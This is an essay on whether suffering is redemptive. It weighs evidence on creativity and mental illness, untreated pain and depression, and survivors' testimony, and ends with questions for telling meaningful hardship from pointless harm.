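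MacCabe and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking at what people had studied. Among 4.45 million Swedes, those who had studied a core artistic subject, such as painting or music, had higher odds of later being hospitalized for schizophrenia (odds ratio 1.90), bipolar disorder (1.62) or depression (1.39). Most had presumably finished their studies before they became ill, so the illness is unlikely to have made them artistic, though early symptoms may have influenced their choice of subject. Illness would also interrupt their later work.

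The healthy siblings are the most informative group. In Sweden, siblings of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder were more likely than others to have creative professions. In records of Denmark's whole labour force between 1995 and 2015, Biasi and colleagues found that people with bipolar disorder were 20% less likely than the general population to have a creative job, but their healthy siblings were 11% more likely. One explanation is that both siblings inherit a tendency towards unusual ideas, which helps in a mild form, but that the full illness makes it harder to use.

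Siblings also share a family background, and Danes from the richest tenth of families were seven times as likely to have creative jobs as those from the poorest tenth. But differences in parental wealth explained at most 8% of the link between bipolar disorder and creative work.

If the misery of the illness helped, we would expect patients to do better than their healthy siblings. They did worse in overall creative employment in both countries, though there were exceptions in particular jobs. Danes with bipolar disorder were 50% more likely than the population to be musicians or composers, and Swedes with it were more than twice as likely as their comparison group to be authors, a larger excess than among their siblings. The result for authors did not hold in Denmark, where people with bipolar disorder were 15% less likely to be writers. The result for musicians is harder to dismiss, but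 bipolar disorder includes periods of high energy and elevated mood as well as depression, and those periods could explain the link with music.

### If a great work did depend on misery

None of these studies rules out that a particular masterpiece depended on its maker's misery. If a masterpiece did, the audience got most of the benefit, while the artist, and often their family, did the suffering. The artist may have gained too, if the work mattered more to them than comfort. We can be glad the work exists and still wish its maker had suffered less.

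Leaving an artist untreated is a decision about work that doesn't exist yet. In the invented population above, 200 of the 100,000 people with a mood disorder were writers, compared with about 89 if they had become writers at the same rate as everyone else. Even if the illness caused the whole difference, and treatment would have eliminated that difference, about 900 people would have to stay ill for each additional writer. Most of those writers would not be great ones. Readers who wanted the extra books would also be asking other people to stay ill so that those books could be written.

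Artists deciding about their own treatment can reasonably consider how it affects their work. Boumans and colleagues interviewed one artist who increased his medication after he stopped sleeping and eating. He felt "a bit dulled", but his creative process continued. Another refused medication, lives in isolation, and says that her only good feeling comes from drawing. In a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2012), Kyaga says that if some features of an illness are beneficial, doctor and patient must agree on what to treat and what to give up for it. A songwriter who finds that a drug flattens their work therefore has a good reason to ask for a lower dose or a different treatment, but wanting another sad album does not give a listener a good reason to want the songwriter left ill.

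## Test the claim on untreated disease and depression

Untreated illness is a harder test of the redemptive claim than the case of a songwriter who asks for a lower dose. The songwriter has a doctor, a drug that works and some say in how to use it. A person whose illness goes untreated didn't choose it, can't stop it and doesn't know when it will end.

Illness can also damage the abilities a person would need to turn it into something good. Wisdom, on Brady's account, requires sustained attention, and a better life story, on Velleman's, requires energy for a next chapter. According to *Access to pain treatment as a human right*, pain can interfere with eating, sleeping, concentrating and being with other people, and can make patients less likely to keep up their treatment. The article cites World Health Organization research in which people with chronic pain were four times more likely to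 have depression or anxiety. Depression does much of the same damage and often takes away hope.

So we have reason to expect the benefits of hardship to shrink as an illness gets worse, though this could be wrong. According to one theory of depression, the loss of concentration is part of how the illness helps.

### Pain without morphine

In 2018 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated that more than 61 million people a year, including over 5 million children, experience "serious health-related suffering", according to NCD Alliance's *61 million+ people face serious health-related suffering yearly*. The term means suffering from illness or injury that needs professional help to relieve. The estimated total was more than 6 billion days a year, an average of about 100 days per person.

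Later estimates are higher. Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%* reports 73.5 million people in 2021, 80% of them in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers had updated the commission's methods, so not all of the difference between the two totals is real growth. Their own series shows a 74% rise since 1990, half of it from population growth and the rest from an increase in conditions such as cancer and dementia. UCLA's *Report Reveals a Significant Global Palliative Care Gap Among Children* puts the number of children at 10.6 million in 2023, or 14% of all sufferers, which implies a total of about 76 million.

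These totals include people who get relief, but most people who need it do not. Rosa, Knaul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards opioid access without excess*, say that about 80% of people in need have poor access to opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine. They repeat the commission's finding that the richest 10% of countries received 90% of the opioid medicines distributed worldwide, while half of all countries shared 1%.

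The gap has narrowed since then. The UN drugs office's *Opioids for Medical Use* shows that the amount available per person rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024, while it fell by 15% in high-income countries. Poorer countries still had less than 6% of the high-income amount in 2024. These figures imply that they had less than 1.5% in 2015.

The shortage persists even though global stocks of pain medicines are sufficient overall, according to the United Nations' *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Morphine is off patent and cheap, and UCLA cites an estimate that $1 million a year would buy pain medicine for every child under 15 who needs it in low-income countries. PAHO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report* finds that the amount used does not match medical need and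 differs widely between countries of similar wealth.

In rural Tanzania, doctors usually find cancer late, when relieving symptoms is often the best they can offer. *Where there is no morphine* reports that many patients there die at home or in hospital with no effective way to ease their physical suffering. It quotes Anne Merriman, a pioneer of palliative care in Africa, who said that "lack of access to morphine is torture".

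Imagine two patients with the same cancer, only one of whom has morphine. Both know they are dying, depend on other people, and have a reason to make peace with a brother. Both can learn whatever lessons come from facing death. A defender of redemptive suffering therefore has to find a good that comes from the pain itself rather than from the illness.

The pain is no longer useful as a signal. The patient might learn endurance from it, but will have little time to use the lesson. It might move the family to compassion, though they would probably feel that for a dying relative anyway. Morphine can make a patient drowsy, so someone might sensibly take less of it and accept more pain to stay alert for a last conversation, but a patient who has no morphine doesn't have that choice.

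Some sufferers cannot learn anything from pain. Premature birth and birth trauma account for 18% of the children in the 2023 estimate, or close to two million. Many of them are presumably too young to reflect on what is happening or to remember it later. Only those who, like Hick, appeal to God and a life after death even try to find a good for these children.

Long-lasting pain doesn't always ruin a life, however. *Beyond Adaptive Mental Functioning With Pain as the Absence of Psychopathology* compared people with and without chronic pain in a sample of 1,498. About 34% of those with chronic pain were flourishing, as were about 35% of those without it, though the people in pain were more likely to be at risk of a mental disorder (29% compared with 17%). These results are evidence against the claim that pain makes a good life impossible, but they don't show that the pain contributed to the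 good lives. A survey of people well enough to fill in a questionnaire also provides little evidence about dying of cancer without morphine.

### Depression as a way of solving problems

The most ambitious defence of depression comes from evolutionary psychology and doesn't depend on survivors' stories. *The bright side of being blue* (Andrews and Thomson, 2009) proposes that depression evolved to help people analyse complex problems, mostly social dilemmas in which a person's goals conflict. For example, someone who discovers a partner's affair may want both to keep the family together and to avoid being hurt again.

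Andrews and Thomson propose that such a problem triggers depression, which makes the person ruminate, going over the problem again and again and becoming hard to distract. The person first works out what caused the problem and then looks for a way to solve it. Because the mind has limited resources, they can't concentrate on much else, which Andrews and Thomson regard as a trade-off for sustained analysis. Once the person has dealt with the problem, the depression should lift.

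If this is right, the survivorship-bias argument is wrong about one of its main examples. A depressed person whose loss of concentration seemed to stop them from growing would be concentrating on something more important.

The theory has some support. *Measuring the Bright Side of Being Blue* cites evidence that people in a depressed mood process information more thoroughly and are more accurate on complex tasks. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective* points out that most depressions end without treatment, whereas a fear of heights usually lasts for life unless the person does something about it. We would expect this if depression helped people solve a problem and ended once the problem was solved. But colds also end without treatment, so recovery alone doesn't show that depression has this function.

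Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues, including Andrews, tested the theory directly in *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* (2020). They assessed 85 patients with moderate to severe depression at a Czech psychiatric hospital, along with 49 healthy people, in weeks 1, 5 and 16. The table shows the averages for week 1. The two thinking scales run from 3 to 12.

| In week 1 | Patients | Healthy people |
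|---|---|---|
| Number of current problems | 4.95 | 1.37 |
| Complexity of the problems | 26.10 | 14.42 |
| Thinking about causes | 8.27 | 5.84 |
| Thinking about solutions | 6.74 | 6.57 |

As the theory predicts, the patients had more problems than the healthy people, found them more complex, and thought more about their causes. But they thought no more about solutions, despite having more than three times as many problems.

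The patients who thought most about solutions in week 1 had a larger fall in symptoms by week 5. This supports the theory, although the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included a few outlying patients. Thinking about solutions did not predict full recovery, and neither kind of thinking made the patients' problems seem less complex later on. The theory says that people feel better *because* they have made progress with their problems, and the study did not find this link. Patients whose problems were simpler at the start were more likely to recover, which is discouraging for people with complex problems, because they are the people the theory says depression helps.

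All the patients were also taking medication, and hospital care included activities such as group therapy. So even the favourable result comes from people who were receiving treatment while they thought about their problems.

In *what's adaptive about depression?*, Yarkoni objects that other mammals don't seem to ruminate over complex analytical problems, so rival evolutionary theories that trace depression to something humans share with them, such as a signal of defeat, need fewer special assumptions. Yarkoni doesn't find these rivals very compelling either.

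Even if Andrews and Thomson are right about how depression evolved, natural selection favours whatever helped our ancestors have surviving descendants, and that can include traits that greatly harm the individual. A trait can also be useful on average and fail badly in a particular case. Someone who has been depressed for two years and is no nearer to solving anything looks like such a failure. And if careful analysis does help, a therapist can help with it, so the theory gives people a reason to seek the right kind of treatment rather than go without.

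### What happens to depressed people later

Sevcikova and colleagues cite research in which about half of untreated depressions ended within a year. This is the best argument for waiting, and some of the people who recover may say that they learned something. But the rest will still be depressed after a year, and nobody can reliably tell the two groups apart at the start.

Treatment doesn't guarantee recovery either. Of the 67 Czech patients assessed in week 5, only 16 had recovered, and of the 51 still in the study in week 16, only 14 (27%) had. The higher recovery rate among untreated people (50%) doesn't show that treatment makes things worse, because the hospital patients were severely ill and their study lasted four months rather than a year.

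People who begin treatment late tend to respond to it less well. The delay may not be the whole cause, since those who wait longest may also have less money, less support or an illness that is harder to treat. A more obvious harm of waiting is that some people may die before they are treated, because depression raises the risk of suicide.

Among survivors, estimates of recovery depend on whom researchers study. *Thriving after therapy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, says that studies of psychiatric patients show low rates of recovery and high rates of relapse. Clinics see a disproportionate number of long cases, so population surveys give a better idea of the usual course. In one such survey, described by The Outline, 39% of 2,528 Canadians diagnosed with major depression had gone at least a year without an episode.

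In *Optimal Well-Being After Major Depression*, Rottenberg, Devendorf and colleagues (2019) measured how many people go on to do very well after depression. They used a representative sample of American adults and reassessed those with major depression ten years later. To count as thriving, a person had to show no sign of depression and pass a cutoff on each of nine aspects of psychological well-being. The researchers based the cutoffs on the top quarter of adults without depression. Nearly 10% of the people who had been depressed met this standard.

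This finding is useful for someone who believes that depression has ended their chances of a good life. The standard was very demanding, and many people who missed it may still have been living well. But The New Times' *What's life like after depression* reports that 20% of people who had never been depressed were thriving by the same standard, so the 10% is not evidence that depression helps.

Suppose the two groups were otherwise alike. Then 20 of every 100 people with depression would have thrived without it, but only 10 did. A defender may still believe that some of those 10 thrived because of the illness. But if depression made five people thrive who otherwise wouldn't have, it must have prevented 15 others from thriving. However many people it helped, it must have prevented 10 more than that from thriving.

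The groups probably differed in other ways too. People who become depressed may already have had worse health or more troubled families, in which case the illness caused only part of the difference. A ten-year follow-up also misses anyone who has died, including by suicide. Rottenberg told The New Times that researchers need better evidence, ideally from following a large group of recovered people for many years to see why some thrive and others don't.

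The 10% figure also doesn't show what would have happened with more or less treatment. The Association for Psychological Science notes that therapy and medication are known to reduce mental illness, but researchers have studied their effect on thriving much less. According to its article *Some People Can Thrive After Depression, Study Finds*, the results suggest that treatment could aim for more than controlling symptoms. Rottenberg's group did not conclude that doctors should leave depression untreated.

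### The dispute over pain in childbirth

Doctors have defended untreated pain before. In 1847 James Young Simpson, a professor of midwifery in Edinburgh, began giving women ether and then chloroform during labour. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics in Philadelphia, was one of his best-known opponents. BLTC Research, which campaigns against suffering, quotes his description of labour pains as "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". In 1856 Meigs still warned that it was morally doubtful for physicians to work against natural forces that God had ordained people "to enjoy or to suffer".

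Meigs defended a claim about God's purpose that no medical evidence could settle. He also argued that pain was part of a healthy labour, and that removing it might weaken or stop the contractions. Many doctors shared this worry, and BLTC Research concedes that Meigs also had a point when he objected that nobody knew what anaesthetics did to the brain.

The claim about contractions was hard to test before 1847 because contractions and pain came together in nearly every labour a doctor had attended. Doctors could not tell from experience whether the birth needed both. Observers then reported that chloroform could stop the pain while the womb kept contracting. Walter Channing's long treatise on the safety of ether in childbirth, published in Boston in 1848, included letters between Simpson and Meigs.

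Simpson also collected statistics showing that fewer surgical patients died when they had an anaesthetic, and gathered reports from doctors in private practice. Opponents replied that the most experienced obstetricians in Philadelphia refused to use anaesthetics in labour. Simpson answered that opinions formed in advance couldn't settle the matter, and compared the resistance to the early resistance to vaccination. Queen Victoria took chloroform for the birth of a son in 1853, and people often credit her with making it respectable, although Meigs evidently remained unconvinced.

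The episode shows that intelligent, experienced people can think a good requires something that only accompanies it. Anaesthesia let doctors carry out Moore's test, as Janaway uses it, in practice rather than only in imagination.

One failed defence of pain doesn't show that people who see value in depression today are wrong. A critic who picks it is choosing a convenient example, and there are examples on the other side. In the 1990s American doctors began prescribing opioids much more freely for many kinds of chronic pain. Rosa and colleagues describe this as the start of the country's overdose epidemic, and say that for some conditions, such as headache and lower back pain, doctors should use opioids only alongside other treatments or not at all. Doctors who had resisted this change would have been right. But their good reason would have been that the drugs were dangerous, and they could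 have said so without claiming that back pain is good for people.

### Being ill and being left alone

A defender can accept most of this and still say, very likely correctly, that some patients gain insight from being ill. But someone deciding about treatment has to compare illness with treatment to illness without it. By the time anyone offers treatment, the patient has already been ill, and may already have learned that they can't control everything or that their friends are kinder than they thought.

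We still need to ask how much more insight people gain from the extra time they spend untreated. Suppose treatment shortens depression by only four months on average, and that five more people in every 100 would learn something valuable if left untreated for those four months. Leaving 100 people untreated then adds 400 months of depression and produces five more insights, or 80 months per insight. The five people who learn something bear 20 of the 400 months, and the other 95 bear 380.

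The figure of five in 100 is invented, and the real one could be higher. It could also be negative, because a person who is getting better has more energy to think about what happened and tell someone else. *The relationship between depressive symptoms, general psychopathology, and well‐being* gives some indirect support for a negative figure. In a small group of patients with major depression, well-being rose clearly in about 41% between the first assessment and the last. Symptoms also fell clearly in nearly nine out of ten of those patients, and nobody whose symptoms got worse gained in well-being. The figures include no untreated group for comparison, and well-being is not the same as insight, but they suggest that gains in well-being usually come with relief from symptoms.

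Treatment could still prevent someone from gaining an insight. A drug might ease the misery that would have pushed a person to leave a bad marriage, and they might stay for another five years. Andrews and Thomson's theory makes this worry more plausible. A good doctor would therefore ask what was going on in the patient's life before the depression began, and help with the marriage as well as the mood. The patient would then have someone to think the problem through with, which they would not have if left alone with it.

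## Decide what weight to give sufferers who say it was worth it

Some people have suffered about as badly as anyone can and still say that it had meaning. Filters on testimony may explain why we hear from so many of them, but they can't show that any one of them is mistaken. This is probably the most serious objection to the survivorship-bias argument, because dismissing these people could be a mistake about suffering and could also wrong them.

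Imagine a lawyer called Ruth who had a severe bowel disease for two years before a doctor diagnosed and treated it. She was often in agony, and she lost her job. Five years later she runs a patients' group and sees much more of her children. Ruth says she found meaning in her illness and is glad it happened. She also tells her brother, who is depressed and wondering whether to see a doctor, that getting through it alone would be good for him. These are three different claims, and someone who believes the first need not believe the others.

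### Frankl's condition

The best-known witness of this kind is Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who spent three years in Nazi camps, including Auschwitz. His parents, brother and wife died. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, first published in German in 1946, Frankl (1992) argues that people can find meaning in what they do, in what or whom they love, and in the attitude they take to unavoidable suffering.

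The restriction to unavoidable suffering is essential. Frankl denies that suffering is necessary for meaning, and says that if people can avoid it, the meaningful thing is to remove its cause, whether psychological, biological or political. He calls unnecessary suffering "masochistic rather than heroic". He acted on this view. According to City Journal's *Yes to Life*, when his father was dying in a camp with fluid on the lungs, Frankl gave him smuggled morphine, and later wrote of having spared him "the unnecessary agony of death".

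Whether suffering is avoidable depends on who could do something about it. A cancer patient in a hospital without morphine may be able to choose only how to face the pain, but the government could have bought the drug. On Frankl's view, the patient may look for meaning in the pain, and the government should still buy the morphine.

The deaths of other sufferers are a weaker objection to Frankl's claim than to most claims that suffering is redemptive. He recalls that most of his fellow prisoners thought their suffering would be meaningless unless they survived. Frankl thought that a life whose meaning depended on the luck of surviving would not be worth living. If the good is facing death with dignity, a prisoner can achieve it in the last hour of life, without living on to grow or tell the story. Frankl wrote that "the best of us did not return", so the people who died may have achieved it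 as often as the survivors, or more often.

But a person must still be able to take an attitude toward their suffering. Frankl seems to go too far in claiming that some freedom always remains, even in psychosis, and that prisoners' decisions, not their conditions, determined whether they behaved like "swine" or "saints". Carel, in *Suffering, Ineffability and Radical Bodily Doubt*, describes intensive-care patients as mostly unconscious, disoriented or unable to speak, and dependent on others for everything. Frankl's view also seems to imply that someone who finds no meaning in agony has decided badly. He would probably have resisted this, because he also says that nobody can command another person to be optimistic.

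Frankl's examples show that people can affirm very severe hardship. A diving accident paralysed Jerry Long from the neck down at 17. Three years later he was taking college courses by telephone and typing with a stick held in his mouth, and he wrote to Frankl that his growth would have been impossible without the suffering. Frankl also cites Yale researchers who were impressed by how many American prisoners of the Vietnam War said they had benefited from captivity, despite torture and solitary confinement. These were reports of perceived growth, and they came only from prisoners who made it home. Frankl gives no figure for how many of them saw no benefit. He anticipates the objection that his examples are exceptions and replies that great things are always rare. His examples are therefore good evidence that people can come to see severe suffering as worthwhile, but no evidence that they usually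 do.

### Whether illness can be edifying

The philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd make a more cautious claim than Frankl. In *Suffering as Transformative Experience* (2019), they argue that some experiences of suffering can give some people, under some material and social conditions, a chance to develop virtues, wisdom or a sense of perspective. For example, people may learn to accept disappointment, live in the present, or revise their goals after a calamity. Carel and Kidd deny that anyone should seek suffering or endure it unnecessarily for these benefits, and they accept that trauma can do permanent damage.

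A sufferer's circumstances affect what they learn from suffering. Suppose Ruth had savings and friends who kept visiting. Carel and Kidd point out that some friends of many chronically ill people stop calling after the diagnosis, so the patients lose comfort and can become bitter. If the same illness would have taught a lonelier, poorer patient nothing, Ruth's growth is partly evidence of what good friends can do.

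Carel and Kidd grant that people might acquire these abilities in other ways, such as from literature. But they think suffering has special advantages as a way of learning them, because we imagine unfamiliar suffering badly, may have few accounts of it to learn from, and remember our own past suffering poorly. Their example is solitary confinement, which disrupts the senses and movement in ways that nobody would guess from watching a film about it. This is a good argument that people can learn what a particular kind of suffering is like only by experiencing it. It is less convincing for an ability such as accepting disappointment, which people can practise on ordinary failures.

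They also suggest that suffering may transform people more than good experiences do, because the sufferer has to make sense of both the experience and having had no choice in it. That could be true of how people see themselves, but Mangelsdorf and colleagues did not find that measured growth was greater after suffering than after good experiences. Even if suffering does change people more, the change can be for the worse.

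Kidd has also written for a general audience about the virtues that illness can help people develop. Brain Support Network quotes him as saying it would be "a terrible failure of empathy" to demand that everyone explore these possibilities. He invites patients to look for something good in their illness, but does not think they have failed if they find nothing.

### Judging a change after it has happened

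Carel and Kidd take the idea of a transformative experience from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Such an experience gives people knowledge they could not have got in any other way and changes what they value. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. The usual way to choose rationally is to compare how much you would value each outcome, but people deciding whether to become parents don't yet know what parenthood will be like for them or what they will care about afterward.

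Serious illness is rarely a choice, but it can change people in both ways. Ruth knows what it is like to live with her disease, and healthy people tend to guess wrongly. Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew (2016), in *Illness as transformative experience*, report that people with conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine it would be. A critic who relies on imagination will therefore probably exaggerate how bad life with these conditions is. But well-being drops sharply around the time of diagnosis, then returns within a year or two to slightly below its earlier level, which shows adaptation rather than benefit.

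Ruth is in a weaker position when she compares her life now with her life before, because the illness changed the values she uses to compare them. Suppose her old life scores 9 out of 10 for work and 4 for family, and her new life scores 3 for work and 8 for family. Suppose also that before the illness, work made up 70% of her overall judgement and family 30%, and that now work makes up 30% and family 70%.

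| Values used | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's values before the illness | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Ruth's values now | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The illness made her life worse by her old values and better by her new ones. She need not have been mistaken either time. Her present approval can't by itself settle whether the illness was worth it, because an experience can make someone approve of a change that harmed them. A person who trusts nobody after an assault, for example, may consider that distrust wise.

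The table also leaves out the two years of pain and the lives Ruth might have had instead. If she had been diagnosed after two months, she might have come to value her family just as much. Carel and Kidd quote Primo Levi, who recognised this problem in his own case. He wrote that he could not know what he would have been without the camp, since that would mean "describing a future that never took place". Yet he wrote that his past, taken as a whole, had made him "richer and surer". He still rejected any talk of Providence, which shows that a person can report a gain from suffering without accepting any justification for it.

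### Adaptive preferences and the risk of dismissing people

A critic might say that Ruth has simply learned to want what she can still have, which is the charge of adaptive preference. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's book *The Minority Body* draws on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to define a preference as adaptive if it arose because a person's options were limited and is for something suboptimal. A woman whose family never let her study, and who says she never wanted to, may have such a preference.

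Barnes argues that physical disability is not in itself bad for people. It may be good, bad or indifferent for someone, depending on what it is combined with. Much of her evidence is the testimony of disabled people who value being disabled, so she must answer the charge that their preferences are adaptive. Jason Marsh's *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (2019) discusses several of her replies. She argues that the charge is circular, because a preference for being disabled counts as adaptive only if being disabled really is worse. She adds that the same reasoning would let people dismiss a gay person who says they are happy being gay, as many people in the 1950s would have done. She also argues that dismissing disabled people's testimony is often a testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for believing someone less because of prejudice.

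Marsh is sympathetic but thinks these replies prove less than Barnes suggests. A sceptic can apply the charge to disability but not to being gay by arguing that only disability is really worse. Marsh also distinguishes between "I value being disabled", "my disability does not make me worse off" and "disabled people in general are not worse off". Lived experience is strong evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, because someone deaf from birth has never been able to hear. Marsh admits to the same kind of ignorance. Marsh feels sure that life as a lawyer in Australia would have been less happy than life as a philosopher in Minnesota, but doubts that anyone can know such a thing.

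The third claim also has to account for disabled people who disagree. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a brittle-bone disorder and says that however much wisdom and love come from living with it, "the disorder itself is not good". In a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. But the study's title describes a "happy majority", so people who refuse resuscitation are not necessarily miserable. Yancey argues that such disagreement does not automatically invalidate a person's testimony about their own well-being. We should trust people who are in a position to know, unless we have a specific reason not to.

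Barnes's defence does not directly apply to severe suffering. A deaf person who likes being deaf may not be suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) notes that disabled people rate their well-being only somewhat below average, and that Barnes limits her argument to physical disability. Someone who cites contented wheelchair users to show that agony or depression is worthwhile treats disability as a kind of suffering, which is the assumption Barnes attacks.

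Her warning against dismissing people does apply here. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their quality of life. A critic likewise needs a particular reason to think that Ruth is wrong about her life. Marsh adds that everyone adapts, so a critic who discounts Ruth's contentment because she has adapted should discount healthy people's contentment too.

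The survivorship-bias argument doesn't depend on the charge of adaptive preference. Ruth can be entirely right about her own life and still be a poor guide to what happened to other people with her disease.

### Justifying another person's pain

When Ruth tells her brother that his depression would be good for him, she is giving a reason for someone else to suffer. In *Useless Suffering*, the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas calls the justification of a neighbour's pain "the source of all immorality". He uses the word "theodicy" for both religious accounts such as Hick's and the secular belief that history turns misery into progress. Levinas, who lost most of his close family in Lithuania to the Nazis, thinks the Holocaust made it obvious that no theodicy was in proportion to the suffering, and made it odious to explain the suffering by the victims' sins. He thinks it also showed, more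 generally, that it is a scandal for me to justify my neighbour's suffering at all.

Levinas treats a person's own suffering differently. He thinks that if I suffer because someone else is suffering, my compassion has meaning, but he warns that turning that compassion into a moral lesson for others would corrupt it.

Levinas's phrase "all immorality" is too strong, since people also do wrong out of greed or carelessness without justifying anybody's pain. Some justifications are also harmless, as when a surgeon who may explain why an operation will hurt would gladly take the pain away if possible. Levinas's warning applies better to justifications that weaken the reason to help, such as Charles Meigs's praise of labour pains in arguing against anaesthesia.

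In *Meaningful and meaningless suffering*, Pihlström argues from Levinas's view and Levi's writing that we have a duty to acknowledge other people's sincere experience of their suffering as meaningless, and not force it into a story where it serves a purpose. His main example is Kuhn's prayer of thanks for escaping the gas chambers. Beppo, a much younger man in the next bunk, knew that he had been selected to die. In his prayer, Kuhn made God responsible for choosing between them and took no notice of what was happening to Beppo.

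Jennifer Geddes, whose reply Pihlström discusses, accepts that we must not impose a meaning on someone else's suffering, but argues that we must not impose meaninglessness on it either. If a sufferer finds comfort in believing that their pain has a purpose, an onlooker should not forbid that belief. The ban on theodicy therefore applies only to what people say about the suffering of others.

Pihlström partly agrees, but doubts that a person's theodicy can stay private, because how we interpret our own case affects how we see everyone else's. That seems true of some beliefs and not others. "God chose to save me" implies something about the man God did not save, but "Looking after my children gave me a reason to get through it" implies nothing about other patients. Ruth can say the second to anyone, though she might wait if the patient beside her has just had terrible news.

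### What would support each of Ruth's claims

Ruth's word is good evidence that she found meaning in her illness, because she knows better than anyone what it means to her. We should believe her unless we have a particular reason to think she is deceiving herself or saying what people want to hear. But we can believe her without thinking that her illness was good. Frankl once asked a doctor who was still in despair two years after his wife's death what would have happened if he had died first. The doctor said that she would have suffered terribly, and Frankl pointed out that by outliving her, he had spared her that grief. The doctor could find meaning in this and still wish that she were alive.

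When Ruth says "I am glad it happened," she may be reporting how she feels, and she is again the best authority on that. She may have met her closest friend on the ward and be unable to wish away the illness that brought them together, while still being furious that it took two years to diagnose. But she may also mean that her life is better than it would have been without the illness. Her word is weaker evidence for that, because she has never lived that other life. Before-and-after tests and comparison groups, including patients who were diagnosed promptly, would be better evidence.

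Ruth's experience gives very little support to "it would be good for you". Her brother has a different illness, and even the same one might change him in ways neither of them can predict. To support the claim, she would need evidence that people like him do better without treatment than with it. A good average result would not be enough, because there could still be a small risk of disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a treatment whose side effects are harmless or slightly beneficial for 98% of patients but leave the other 2% totally paralysed, with severe chronic pain. A patient could reasonably refuse it even if the average looked acceptable.

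The witnesses who take meaning in suffering most seriously do not support Ruth's advice either. Frankl would tell her brother to remove the cause of his suffering if he can, and he accepted drug treatment for depressions with a biochemical cause. Carel and Kidd reject enduring suffering unnecessarily in order to learn what one might from it. Ruth can believe what she says about her own two years and still take her brother to the doctor.

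## Separate meaningful hardship from pointless harm

Frankl's advice to remove the cause of suffering wherever possible suits Ruth's brother, but it can't be the whole rule. A runner could avoid nearly all the pain of a marathon by staying at home, and few people would tell every runner to do so. Writers on the subject mention six features that help to tell hardship worth keeping from hardship worth ending. They work best as questions:

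1. **Choice:** Did the person choose the hardship, or do they endorse it now that it has come?
2. **Limits:** Will it end, and is there a ceiling on how bad it can get?
3. **Exit:** Can the person stop it without paying a ruinous price?
4. **Abilities:** Does it leave them able to think, work and care about other people?
5. **Good:** Does it lead to something they value, or form part of it?
6. **Need:** Is it true that no milder route leads to that good?

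Hardship is meaningful if it is connected to a good the person values and leaves them able to reach that good. It is pointless harm if it brings them nothing they couldn't have had with less hardship. The questions about abilities, good and need therefore bear most directly on whether a hardship is meaningful or pointless. The questions about choice, limits and exit matter partly because the other answers may be wrong, and someone who can stop can correct the mistake.

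One hardship can also include both meaningful and pointless suffering. The long runs in marathon training are meaningful to most people who do them, but running on a broken foot is usually pointless.

### Hardship people choose

Bloom, in *The Sweet Spot*, argues that people want meaning as well as pleasure, and that the projects at the centre of our lives would matter less to us if they were easy. He borrows an example from C. S. Lewis. There is little good to say about going hungry because you have no food, but fasting can show self-control. Someone who is fasting may be just as hungry, but they have a reason for it and can stop at any time.

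In IAI's interview *The pleasure of suffering*, Bloom says that "most suffering is awful" and that he is defending only the chosen kind. He thinks a meaningful pursuit needs some struggle, or at least a risk that weighs on the person, but he doubts that more suffering beyond that brings more meaning. He says an unfit person might do well to train for a 10K, but probably not for an Ironman triathlon. Bloom also uses "suffering" to cover hot baths and scary movies, which most people who seek them out enjoy on the whole.

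Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that people in poor countries report more meaning in their lives than people in rich ones, but religion or close families could explain that just as well as hardship. He notes that the jobs people find most meaningful, such as medicine, often involve other people's pain. But this is evidence that doctors find meaning in dealing with their patients' pain, not that the patients find meaning in it.

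Choosing a hardship is not enough to make it worthwhile. According to Kirkus Reviews, Bloom accepts that some chosen pain is neither educational nor healthy. People also choose hardships without knowing what to expect, or because a group they want to join demands them.

### Effort, and difficulty that teaches

People often value things more when they have worked for them. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) describes research in which people paid more for objects they had built themselves than for the same objects built by experts, and gave more to charity when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic. Effort justification probably explains part of this, but it is unlikely to explain why rats and locusts also value food more after working for it. Food may seem better to them by contrast with the unpleasant state they were in before.

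The feeling that an effort was worthwhile is weak evidence that it achieved anything. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) cite research in which people saw more purpose in objectively meaningless tasks when the tasks were harder. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) studied effort and meaning in 2,569 people. The feeling may be enough for a hobby, since a runner who wants meaning from training and finds it has got what they wanted. But a law firm that says long hours produce better lawyers needs evidence that they do, and the survivors' pride isn't enough.

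Research on learning provides evidence of this kind, because researchers can test whether the harder method worked. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) reports an experiment with 350 students in two lecture groups. For four weeks, one group did 84 homework problems grouped by topic, usually three in a row on each. The other group did the same problems in a mixed order, so that each problem required a different method from the one before. The groups then swapped for another four weeks. At the end of each stage, the students took a surprise test with new and harder problems.

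| | Grouped problems | Mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Homework answers correct, stage 1 | 74% | 69% |
| Homework answers correct, stage 2 | 76% | 67% |
| Ratings of having learned "well" or better, stage 1 | 57% | 51% |
| Ratings of having learned "well" or better, stage 2 | 48% | 40% |
| Average score on surprise test, stage 1 | 43% | 54% |
| Average score on surprise test, stage 2 | 27% | 47% |

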